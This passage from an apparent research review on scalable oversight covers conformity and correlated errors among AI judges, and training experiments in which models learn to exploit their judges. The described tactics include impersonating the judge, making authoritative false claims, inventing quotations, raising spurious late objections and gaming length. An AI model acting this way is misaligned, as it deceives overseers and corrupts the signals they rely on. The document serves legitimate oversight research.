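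Discussion seems to have helped identical judges so little because of conformity, the tendency to adopt the majority's view. In three-judge panels that did not have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answer 25 percent of the time and judges in the majority 8 percent. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54 and 5 percent.

Conformity would be harmless if minority judges kept correct answers and gave up mistaken ones. In panels of three identical judges, minority judges gave up correct answers 26 percent of the time and mistaken answers 18 percent of the time. The pattern reversed in mixed panels, where they gave up correct answers 19 percent of the time and mistaken answers 26 percent of the time. The difference in identical panels was not statistically significant, and it may have arisen because judges told to hold a mistaken belief were following that instruction. It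 is therefore premature to read the result as a challenge to debate's premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as Carro and colleagues suggest it could be. The reversal in mixed panels was significant only in panels of seven.

Other experiments leave little doubt that models conform. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports on 23 models facing a group that unanimously gave a wrong answer. On average, they abandoned their own correct answer on 23 percent of multiple-choice questions and 71 percent of questions that asked them to recall a fact in their own words. They mostly switched to the group's answer, so the pressure did more than make them unsure. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), each model faced seven peers, and the number supporting the correct answer varied. When none did, small models followed the wrong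 answer 28 percent of the time and medium-sized ones 10 percent. These rates barely changed until the peers supporting the correct answer approached a majority. Large models followed the wrong answer only 7 percent of the time when no peer supported the correct one, and less with each peer who did.

An overseer can easily avoid this problem by collecting every judge's answer before any of them confer. Even then, combining their votes helps little if the judges make the same mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tried all ten possible three-member juries from its five best small models, and the best jury beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points.

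### How alike models' mistakes are

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one set of four-option questions, this happened 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if the models had chosen at random among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another set, where most questions had ten options, it happened 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, and so did accurate models from different companies.

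Some of this agreement arises because one wrong option is more tempting than the others and would mislead people too. The measure also leaves out how often two models both get a question wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a broader measure called CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree if they were independent but equally accurate:

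CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, both would be right 64 percent of the time and would pick the same wrong answer 1.3 percent of the time, so they would agree on 65.3 percent of questions. If they actually agree on 80 percent, CAPA divides the excess agreement (0.147) by the largest possible excess (0.347), which gives 0.42. A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent models would, and 1 means that they always agree. The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option, so a near tie counts differently from a confident choice.

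Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. All the questions were multiple-choice, so the result may not fully apply to judgments that models write in their own words.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The errors of five much weaker open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.20. Choosing judges from different companies hardly reduced the correlation, since the errors of leading models from different providers were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models.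 Pairing a leading model with a weak one lowered the correlation to 0.07.

Wrong reference answers could account for part of the 0.56 correlation between the strongest models, but probably not most of it. When a reference answer is wrong, good judges will all appear to make the same mistake. If just 2 percent of the reference answers were wrong, judges this accurate would show a correlation of about 0.2 even if they were otherwise independent.

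People's errors seem to correlate less than models' errors do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three older models' forecasting errors and cites earlier research that found 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. The people and models answered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

### When the judge shares the debater's mistakes

Extra judges do not help correct errors that the judges share, and even a single judge can be useless if it makes the same errors as the model under review.

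Suppose a model checks 1,000 tables in the drug report and misreads 100 of them. A judge who errs on a tenth of the tables, independently of the model, will pass about 10 of the misreadings. Seven judges who all err on that same tenth will also pass about 10, so the six extra judges add nothing, but the panel still catches most of the model's mistakes. If the judge instead shares 60 of the model's misreadings, at least 60 get through, and a panel of seven such judges would pass those 60 unanimously.

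Kim and colleagues observed this effect when they used one model's answers to grade the others. Each judge gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. It gave too little credit to more accurate models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answer was wrong. The second error is especially a problem for scalable oversight, where the supervisor is expected to be weaker than the model it supervises.

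Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 others without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models whose answers resembled their own on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this reflected accuracy, because better models deserve higher scores and also resemble good judges more. Correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. They note that this does not prove similarity causes the favouritism, since nobody has a good way to make a model less similar to another without also making it worse.

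In debate, a shared mistake can also keep the debaters from asking the right question. If both debaters are copies of a model that misreads the table on page 212, neither will challenge the other's reading, and the judge will never see the table. Even a human judge who would have read it correctly can't correct the mistake.

An overseer needs judges who differ from one another to protect against the first kind of overlap, and judges who differ from the debaters to protect against the second. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, tried to do both by giving less weight to judges who shared mistakes with the rest of the panel or with the model under review. They measured whether two models failed together more often than the difficulty of the questions would predict, counting failures on easy questions more heavily.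 Their weighting was 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote. Measuring the overlap requires questions with known answers, and the overlap may be different on the questions that matter.

### How many judges a panel is worth

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides figures for the formula that converts correlated jurors into an equivalent number of independent ones. Nine models from seven families classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. This task is close to a leaf question about whether a table supports a sentence in the summary. The reference answer for each pair was the one that most of 100 people had chosen.

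The models were wrong 32 percent of the time on average. Two independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong on about 11 percent of the pairs, but a typical two of these judges were both wrong on about 19 percent. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.391, so the panel is worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent judges.

Five of the nine judges would have been almost as useful, equivalent to 1.95 independent judges, and an unlimited number of similar judges could never be equivalent to more than 2.6. Kim and colleagues' 60 percent can't go into this formula, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The formula needs the correlation between whether one judge is wrong and whether another is.

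Kohli estimates that majority voting would have been right about 94 percent of the time if the judges had been independent. It was right 72 percent of the time, about four points better than the average judge and no better than the best one. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong 9 percent of the time. Weighting the judges by their past accuracy barely helped, and asking them to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Panels of human annotators on the same kind of task were equivalent to an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, assuming all annotators are interchangeable.

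It would be a mistake to choose a panel by this number alone. These are Hossain and colleagues' results on 400 pairs of responses:

| Panel | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five weak open models | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six leading models | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six leading and five weak models | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

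The most independent panel was not the most accurate, because independence can't make up for judges who are often wrong. But on 300 pairs from a safety dataset, where the leading models had a much smaller advantage, the mixed panel was more accurate than the three strongest models, at 71 percent against 68.

Even when judges are equally accurate, the formula can't predict how often their majority vote will be wrong. Suppose three judges each get 20 of 100 questions wrong, and each pair shares 10 mistakes. The correlation is 0.375, and the panel is worth 1.7 independent judges. If all three fail on the same 10 questions, the majority is wrong on 10. But if each pair shares a different 10, the majority is wrong on 30, which is worse than a single judge. The second case is safer under a rule that accepts a claim only when all three approve, because that rule could let through false claims on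 10 questions in the first case and none in the second.

Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves a general version of this point. No vote can be right when every judge is wrong, and the average correlation between pairs of judges does not determine how often that happens. All 67 models in his study failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or about 5 percent, while estimates based on pairs of models put the rate at about 2 percent. The true rate is uncertain because there were so few of these failures, but it limits how accurate a vote can be, however many judges are added from the same pool.

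Most panels don't get near that limit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98 percent of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the models' majority vote was right on only 84 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time, so the correct answer was often outvoted. Picking the best model in advance isn't simple, because it requires questions with known answers.

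Averages can also hide a small group of judges with a common weakness. Hossain and colleagues simulated this by reversing the reference answers on questions where judges prone to favouring one position had backed the same response. Majority decisions became less reliable, yet the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the formula's estimate of the number of independent judges rose from 3.4 to 6.0. A debater seeking votes would have good reason to target such a group. None of the panels in these experiments faced a debater trained to do that, and Carro and colleagues' debaters argued for fixed statements without knowing what the judges believed.

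## Training experiments in which models learn to exploit a judge

A judge's mistake on one answer in a thousand does little harm as long as the answers stay the same, but training changes them. Suppose the judge approves half of a model's honest answers and every answer that contains a certain trick, which at first appears in one answer in a thousand. If each round of training makes a behaviour more common in proportion to how often the judge approves it, the odds of the trick double every round. After ten rounds half the answers contain the trick, and after 15 rounds 97 percent do.

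Random errors don't spread this way, because no behaviour triggers them more often than another. As Christiano pointed out, right answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect automatic checkers. In one study, a model reached 72 percent on a mathematics test even though the checker reversed its verdicts on 40 percent of the training questions, compared with 76 percent without reversals. But another model's training collapsed when the checker reversed 30 percent of its verdicts.

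Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random and systematic errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained two small models to add and subtract decimals, planting errors in an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors delayed learning but hardly changed final accuracy. To test systematic errors, they made the checker approve any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the models learned to open with it and otherwise reasoned much as before, but their accuracy levelled off too low because wrong answers containing the word were rewarded as much as right ones. When the word was "python", the models started writing imitation program code and making up its output. Their accuracy ended at 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under the perfect checker.

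This collapse depended on how often the model already produced the word and how much reward it gained from it. The initial rate of false approvals did not predict the collapse, which could happen even when that rate was very low. If a word won approval only half the time, the reward was too small for the model to learn to use it. Gupta and Joshi report that with a perfect checker on every tenth training step, training that had plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse took a perfect checker on every second step, and even then the models kept using the word.

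### Which mistakes a model finds

A model can learn to exploit a judge's mistake only if it happens to produce an answer that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin therefore multiply how often a model produces each kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026). Suppose a model produces one kind once in 10,000 answers and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, while the model produces another kind once in 100 answers and the judge accepts it 30 percent of the time. In 10,000 answers, the first kind earns about one reward and the second about 30, so the model will probably learn the second first.

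The model came to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main training runs. This product correctly identified the first exploited mistake in all 12, while the judge's acceptance rate alone identified it in six. Lyu and colleagues had planted the bad answers in the model's earlier training data because their small model almost never produced them by itself. The experiment therefore explains which weakness a model finds first, but provides little evidence about how often models find one without such help. In several runs, the model later switched to a different mistake that the judge accepted more often.

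All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward is from the average for that question. An accepted answer scores about 2.5 above average if it is the only one of eight that the judge accepts, but only 0.5 if the judge accepts six. On a hard question, a wrongly accepted answer may be the only one in its group to receive any reward, and it then has a large influence on what the model learns. This is a problem for scalable oversight, which is meant for hard questions.

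The mistakes that fool a judge can be ordinary. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school arithmetic problems against a range of AI judges, in 12 combinations. The judges saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. In a typical answer that fooled one of the stronger judges, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. The table shows how the smaller model's answers to new problems changed over 150 training steps.

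| Judge, with its size in billions of parameters | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 (1) | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| OLMo-2 (7) | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.1 (8) | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |

No combination of model and judge raised accuracy by more than four points. To test whether the judges caused these results, Wang also trained both models on the correct answers. The larger model gained about five points and the smaller one did not reliably improve, but neither got worse. The judges therefore explain why the smaller model's accuracy fell in the table, but not why it failed to rise.

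Wang tested whether hacking depends on the judge's own ability or on the gap between the judge and the model it supervises. A 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger advantage over the smaller model than a 7-billion-parameter judge had over the larger model. If the gap determined how soon a judge was fooled, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long, but it was fooled about 3.5 times sooner. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start were fooled less severely, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations.

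That favours the explanation based on the judge's own ability, but 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations statistically. They also tell us little about scalable oversight, which is meant for judges weaker than the models they supervise. Only one judge was smaller than the model it supervised, and it solved the problems about as well as that model did. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter rows of the table show that knowing a judge's size is no substitute for testing it.

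### Adding a critic during training

An opponent who points out the judge's mistakes might keep a model from exploiting them. Debate was designed as a training method, but most tests with AI judges have used models that had already been trained. An early exception, *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* by Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), reported that judges became more accurate when the debaters had trained against copies of themselves. Those debaters argued for assigned answers, so the experiment could not show whether training improves a model's own answers.

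Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind on hard competition-style mathematics problems. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge supplies the rewards. The model in training was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The model was slightly worse than the judge when training began but soon overtook it.

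In the debate condition, one copy of the model, Alice, writes a solution, and a second copy, Bob, writes a critique. The judge reads both and decides eight times whether Alice's final answer is correct. If it accepts the answer six times, Alice earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25. Both roles train the same underlying model, and both can reason privately before writing. The comparison condition has no Bob, and Alice trains on the judge's reward alone. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to monitor training, but neither condition trained on them.

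Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy rose and then fell. She began inserting comments into her solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90 percent of her solutions contained such comments 30 percent of the way through training, and nearly all did by the 60 percent mark. She also claimed that problems were flawed and wrote in an authoritative tone. The judge's written verdicts shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, even though the judge had not changed.

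With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed about as closely related to the truth for much longer, and accuracy did not fall after its peak. It levelled off at around 40 percent of the way through training. The peaks on new problems were:

| What Alice trained on | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| The judge's reward alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge alone and training on the correct answers. The gain at the peak is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that performance didn't decline afterward. A developer without the correct answers can't tell when performance peaks and stop training there. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9 percent chance that debate is the better method, but they acknowledge that this is too confident because it treats several answers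 to one problem as independent.

Some of the difference in timing may come from slower learning, since a model that learns more slowly will take longer to learn tricks. To keep the two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its original value and used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions. Slower learning is probably not the whole explanation, because matches between earlier and later versions of Alice and Bob suggest that both had largely stopped improving by the time accuracy levelled off. A comparison run without Bob at the same reduced rate would show how much slower learning contributes.

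Kenton and colleagues don't know why accuracy stopped short of the level reached with correct answers. One clue comes from an extra experiment that trained only Bob, with the correct answers available. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well when rewarded for his own verdict, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict. This judge was often hard to convince of the truth, which limits what even an honest critic can achieve.

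Another of their experiments suggests why judge hacking is so persistent. When the models had only a fifth of the problems to train on, the one trained on correct answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. The difference was smaller for the one trained on the judge's reward. A trick that works on the judge probably works on any problem, whereas mathematical skill may be specific to a kind of problem.

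### The critic exploits the judge too

Bob's reward also depends on the judge, and he has the advantage of replying to a solution that can no longer change. In preliminary runs without a limit on his critiques, they grew longer until he won on almost every problem, because length swayed the judge. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues conclude that, with current models and protocols, debate training leads by default to hacking the judge unless something restricts the players.

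Penalising Bob for every word over a limit solved the problem. Training went similarly with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words, and peak accuracy was comparable. At 150 words Bob became more aggressive, used bold text and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the debate, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable.

Even with the limit, Bob was a poor model of an honest critic. He pointed out steps that Alice had skipped, and the judge found these criticisms convincing, but he also quibbled over the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct, but by the end he rarely did. One version of his instructions told him that his primary duty was to the truth and that he should confirm correct solutions. This didn't change what he learned, because his reward for winning outweighed the instructions.

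Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that this matters less than it seems, because developers would use Bob only in training. Once the model is in use, they keep only Alice's first answer, so a Bob who lies is acceptable if he makes that answer better. But a critic who attacks every answer is much less useful to an overseer who wants to rely on the verdict itself, for example on whether the drug report is sound. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also worry that a limit strict enough to prevent hacking may keep Bob from explaining a subtle flaw. A misused statistical test in a drug trial could easily take more than 150 words to explain to someone who isn't a statistician.

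A critic can also mislead the judge without stopping the other debater from improving. Kenton and colleagues discuss a concurrent experiment in which a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters debated mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to raise spurious objections to them, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer debates, the critic agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the last turn, when the other side could no longer reply. Kenton and colleagues note that the model could already solve most of the problems, and they think its trainers cut its reasoning short for this reason, to leave room for improvement.

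These results are compatible because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong answers. Suppose the critic's attacks reduce approval of right answers from 90 to 50 percent and approval of wrong ones from 30 to 5 percent. The judge now rejects half of all right answers, but a right answer still earns 0.45 more on average than a wrong one, compared with 0.6 before, so the other debater continues to learn. If the critic wins every debate, both kinds of answer earn nothing and the other debater has no difference in reward to learn from, which is roughly what happened when Bob had no length limit.

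Kenton and colleagues also tried several simpler remedies, but none worked. Having the judge choose the better of two solutions led to faster hacking, because the judge chose partly on grounds other than correctness. Debate did no better than training without a critic when the critic didn't train alongside Alice or when draws were possible.

In the experiment most relevant to decomposition, they asked Alice to write her solution as short numbered steps so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training and then fell quickly. They suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics. But nobody challenged individual steps, and the judge still had to rule on the whole answer. The experiment therefore tested the layout of a decomposed argument without the questioning that is supposed to expose a bad step.

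### When a judge can use the help

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge further by preventing it from reasoning in private and limiting its verdicts to under fifty words. Training without a critic then went wrong very quickly. Adding one critique helped. Letting Alice reply to the critique had made no difference with the stronger judge, but here it helped more, bringing accuracy almost back to the level debate had reached with that judge.

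The debaters' arguments were less encouraging. Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution and claimed that she had misread the problem, often in capital letters. Alice responded in capitals with accusations of her own. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after hearing both sides. A reply may be most useful when the critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't recognise a bluff without help.

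In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied how much a critic helps a judge when no model is being trained. The judges could see all the evidence. Earlier tests with weak AI judges in this condition had found small gains from debate or none. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, a second copy of that model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition was a form of consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its own answer without a critic. The gains below are on a 100-point scale that gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions.

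| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the instructions |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

Debate helped only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at recognising whether a solution was correct. The debater was the stronger problem solver in all five pairs, so that alone was not enough. The judge also had to check what the critic said. In the pairs that benefited, judges almost always worked through the problem themselves. In the gpt-oss pair, the judge worked through the problem in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts when it heard only the proposer. With a critic, that fell to 16 to 31 percent,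 as the judge summarised the disagreement instead of settling it.

Both conditions held in three of the five pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The sample is also small, and the pairs that benefited were the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers that adds results from mathematics, describes the threshold for benefiting as a minimum level of ability in the judge.

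Where debate helped, it mainly stopped judges from approving wrong solutions, an error that a model in training can exploit. Nearly all the benefit came from the first critique rather than later rounds. These results are consistent with the result from the weakened Gemini judge, because these critics had not been trained to win and so had no practice in bluffing. However, a critic's usefulness before training is a poor guide to its usefulness afterwards. An overseer who measures only how well the critic recognises mistakes would miss how training changes the way it uses that ability.

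### Two or three turns, and an answer key

In these debates, the judge reads a complete solution, usually one critique, and at most a reply or two, then rules on the final answer. None of the debates breaks a problem into a tree of subquestions, so these experiments, like the studies with human judges, measure verdicts on whole debates instead of leaf judgments.

The instructions to judge only the final answer also make the task harder, because Alice's answer may be correct by luck even if Bob shows that a step is faulty. The judge then has to work out the right answer itself, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary. A debate about whether each step follows from the last would test debate's theoretical advantage more fairly.

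Researchers chose these tasks because they have known answers, which are needed to detect hacking. Without an answer key, an overseer of the first Gemini experiment would have seen only that the judge approved more and more solutions. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive arguments to be harder to distinguish from sound ones when correctness is subjective, but they have not yet tested this.

They tested whether debate can overcome bad intentions by instructing Alice to give wrong answers. At first she complied, sometimes so clumsily that she wrote she was "supposed to give a wrong answer". Training then taught her to ignore the instruction, and her peak accuracy was close to its usual level. But Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test. A model that follows a bad instruction is easier to correct than one that has learned a bad goal and hides it.

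Finally, all the judges were AI models, partly because training requires so many verdicts. Even one of Wang's short runs needed 64 verdicts at each of 150 steps. At five minutes each, those 9,600 verdicts would take a person 800 hours. People would probably recognize a solution that impersonates the judge, but a fluent solution with one wrong sum could fool a tired reader as easily as it fooled the models.

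Few experiments have tried more elaborate protocols. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play a version of prover-estimator debate on tasks with checkable answers. They report that the incentives failed even though they had carefully matched the rewards to the theory.

### Checking the checker

In 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used a recursive scheme to train a capable model that writes mathematical proofs (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). Proofs have no final number to compare with an answer key, so the researchers trained a judge to read proofs and find their faults, then trained a second judge to check the first.

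1. The team collected 17,503 competition problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs as 1 for complete, 0.5 for sound with minor errors, or 0 for fundamentally flawed.
2. A verifier learned to write a list of faults and give a score. The closer its score was to the mathematicians', the more reward it earned.
3. Mathematicians then scored the verifier's written criticisms, and a second checker, the meta-verifier, learned to predict those scores.
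4. The verifier trained again. This time its reward was its score for accuracy multiplied by the meta-verifier's score for its criticisms.
5. A proof writer trained on the verifier's scores, and its new proofs provided harder material for the next round of verifier training.

The third step was necessary because the first verifier could easily cheat. It could invent faults in a bad proof and still earn full reward, as long as it gave the proof the right score. With the meta-verifier added, the average quality rating of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores for the proofs remained as accurate as before. However, these ratings came from the meta-verifier, and the verifier had just been trained to raise them. Judge hacking would also have raised them, so ratings by mathematicians would have been stronger evidence.

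People in this scheme made their leaf judgments on whole proofs and whole written criticisms, not on single steps. The scheme assumes that confirming an alleged fault is easier than finding one, as Nie and colleagues also found in their work on AI-written proofs. It gives people a narrower question without requiring anyone to break the proof into a tree.

The proof writer also had to assess its own work. Its reward was

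0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (quality of the self-assessment).

The model receives a reward of 0.24 for a worthless proof if it describes the faults accurately, and nothing if it claims the proof is perfect. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier could easily find errors in them.

In the last two rounds, the team replaced the mathematicians' labels with automatic ones. The verifier read each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier voted on whether the reported faults were real. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the readings that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score. If no reading turned up a real fault, the proof counted as correct. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. Shao and colleagues report that the automatic labels agreed well with experts' judgments, but give no figure.

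The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 73.8 percent on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the model's own verifier. For the hardest problems, the system kept improving a pool of proofs until one passed 64 separate checks or the system had completed 16 rounds. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks.

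This is stronger evidence than a rising reward would be that a model can train against a learned judge and still produce correct answers. But without a comparison run that kept the verifier fixed, it isn't clear how much of the success came from retraining the verifier as the proofs improved. Experts can also reliably grade solutions to competition problems, which helped both in training and in the final test.

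The automatic labels are the weakest part of the system on harder material. Repeated readings don't catch a fault that the verifier never notices, and the verifier, the meta-verifier and the proof writer may well miss the same faults because they came from closely related models. The system would then label the faulty proof correct and use it to train the next verifier.
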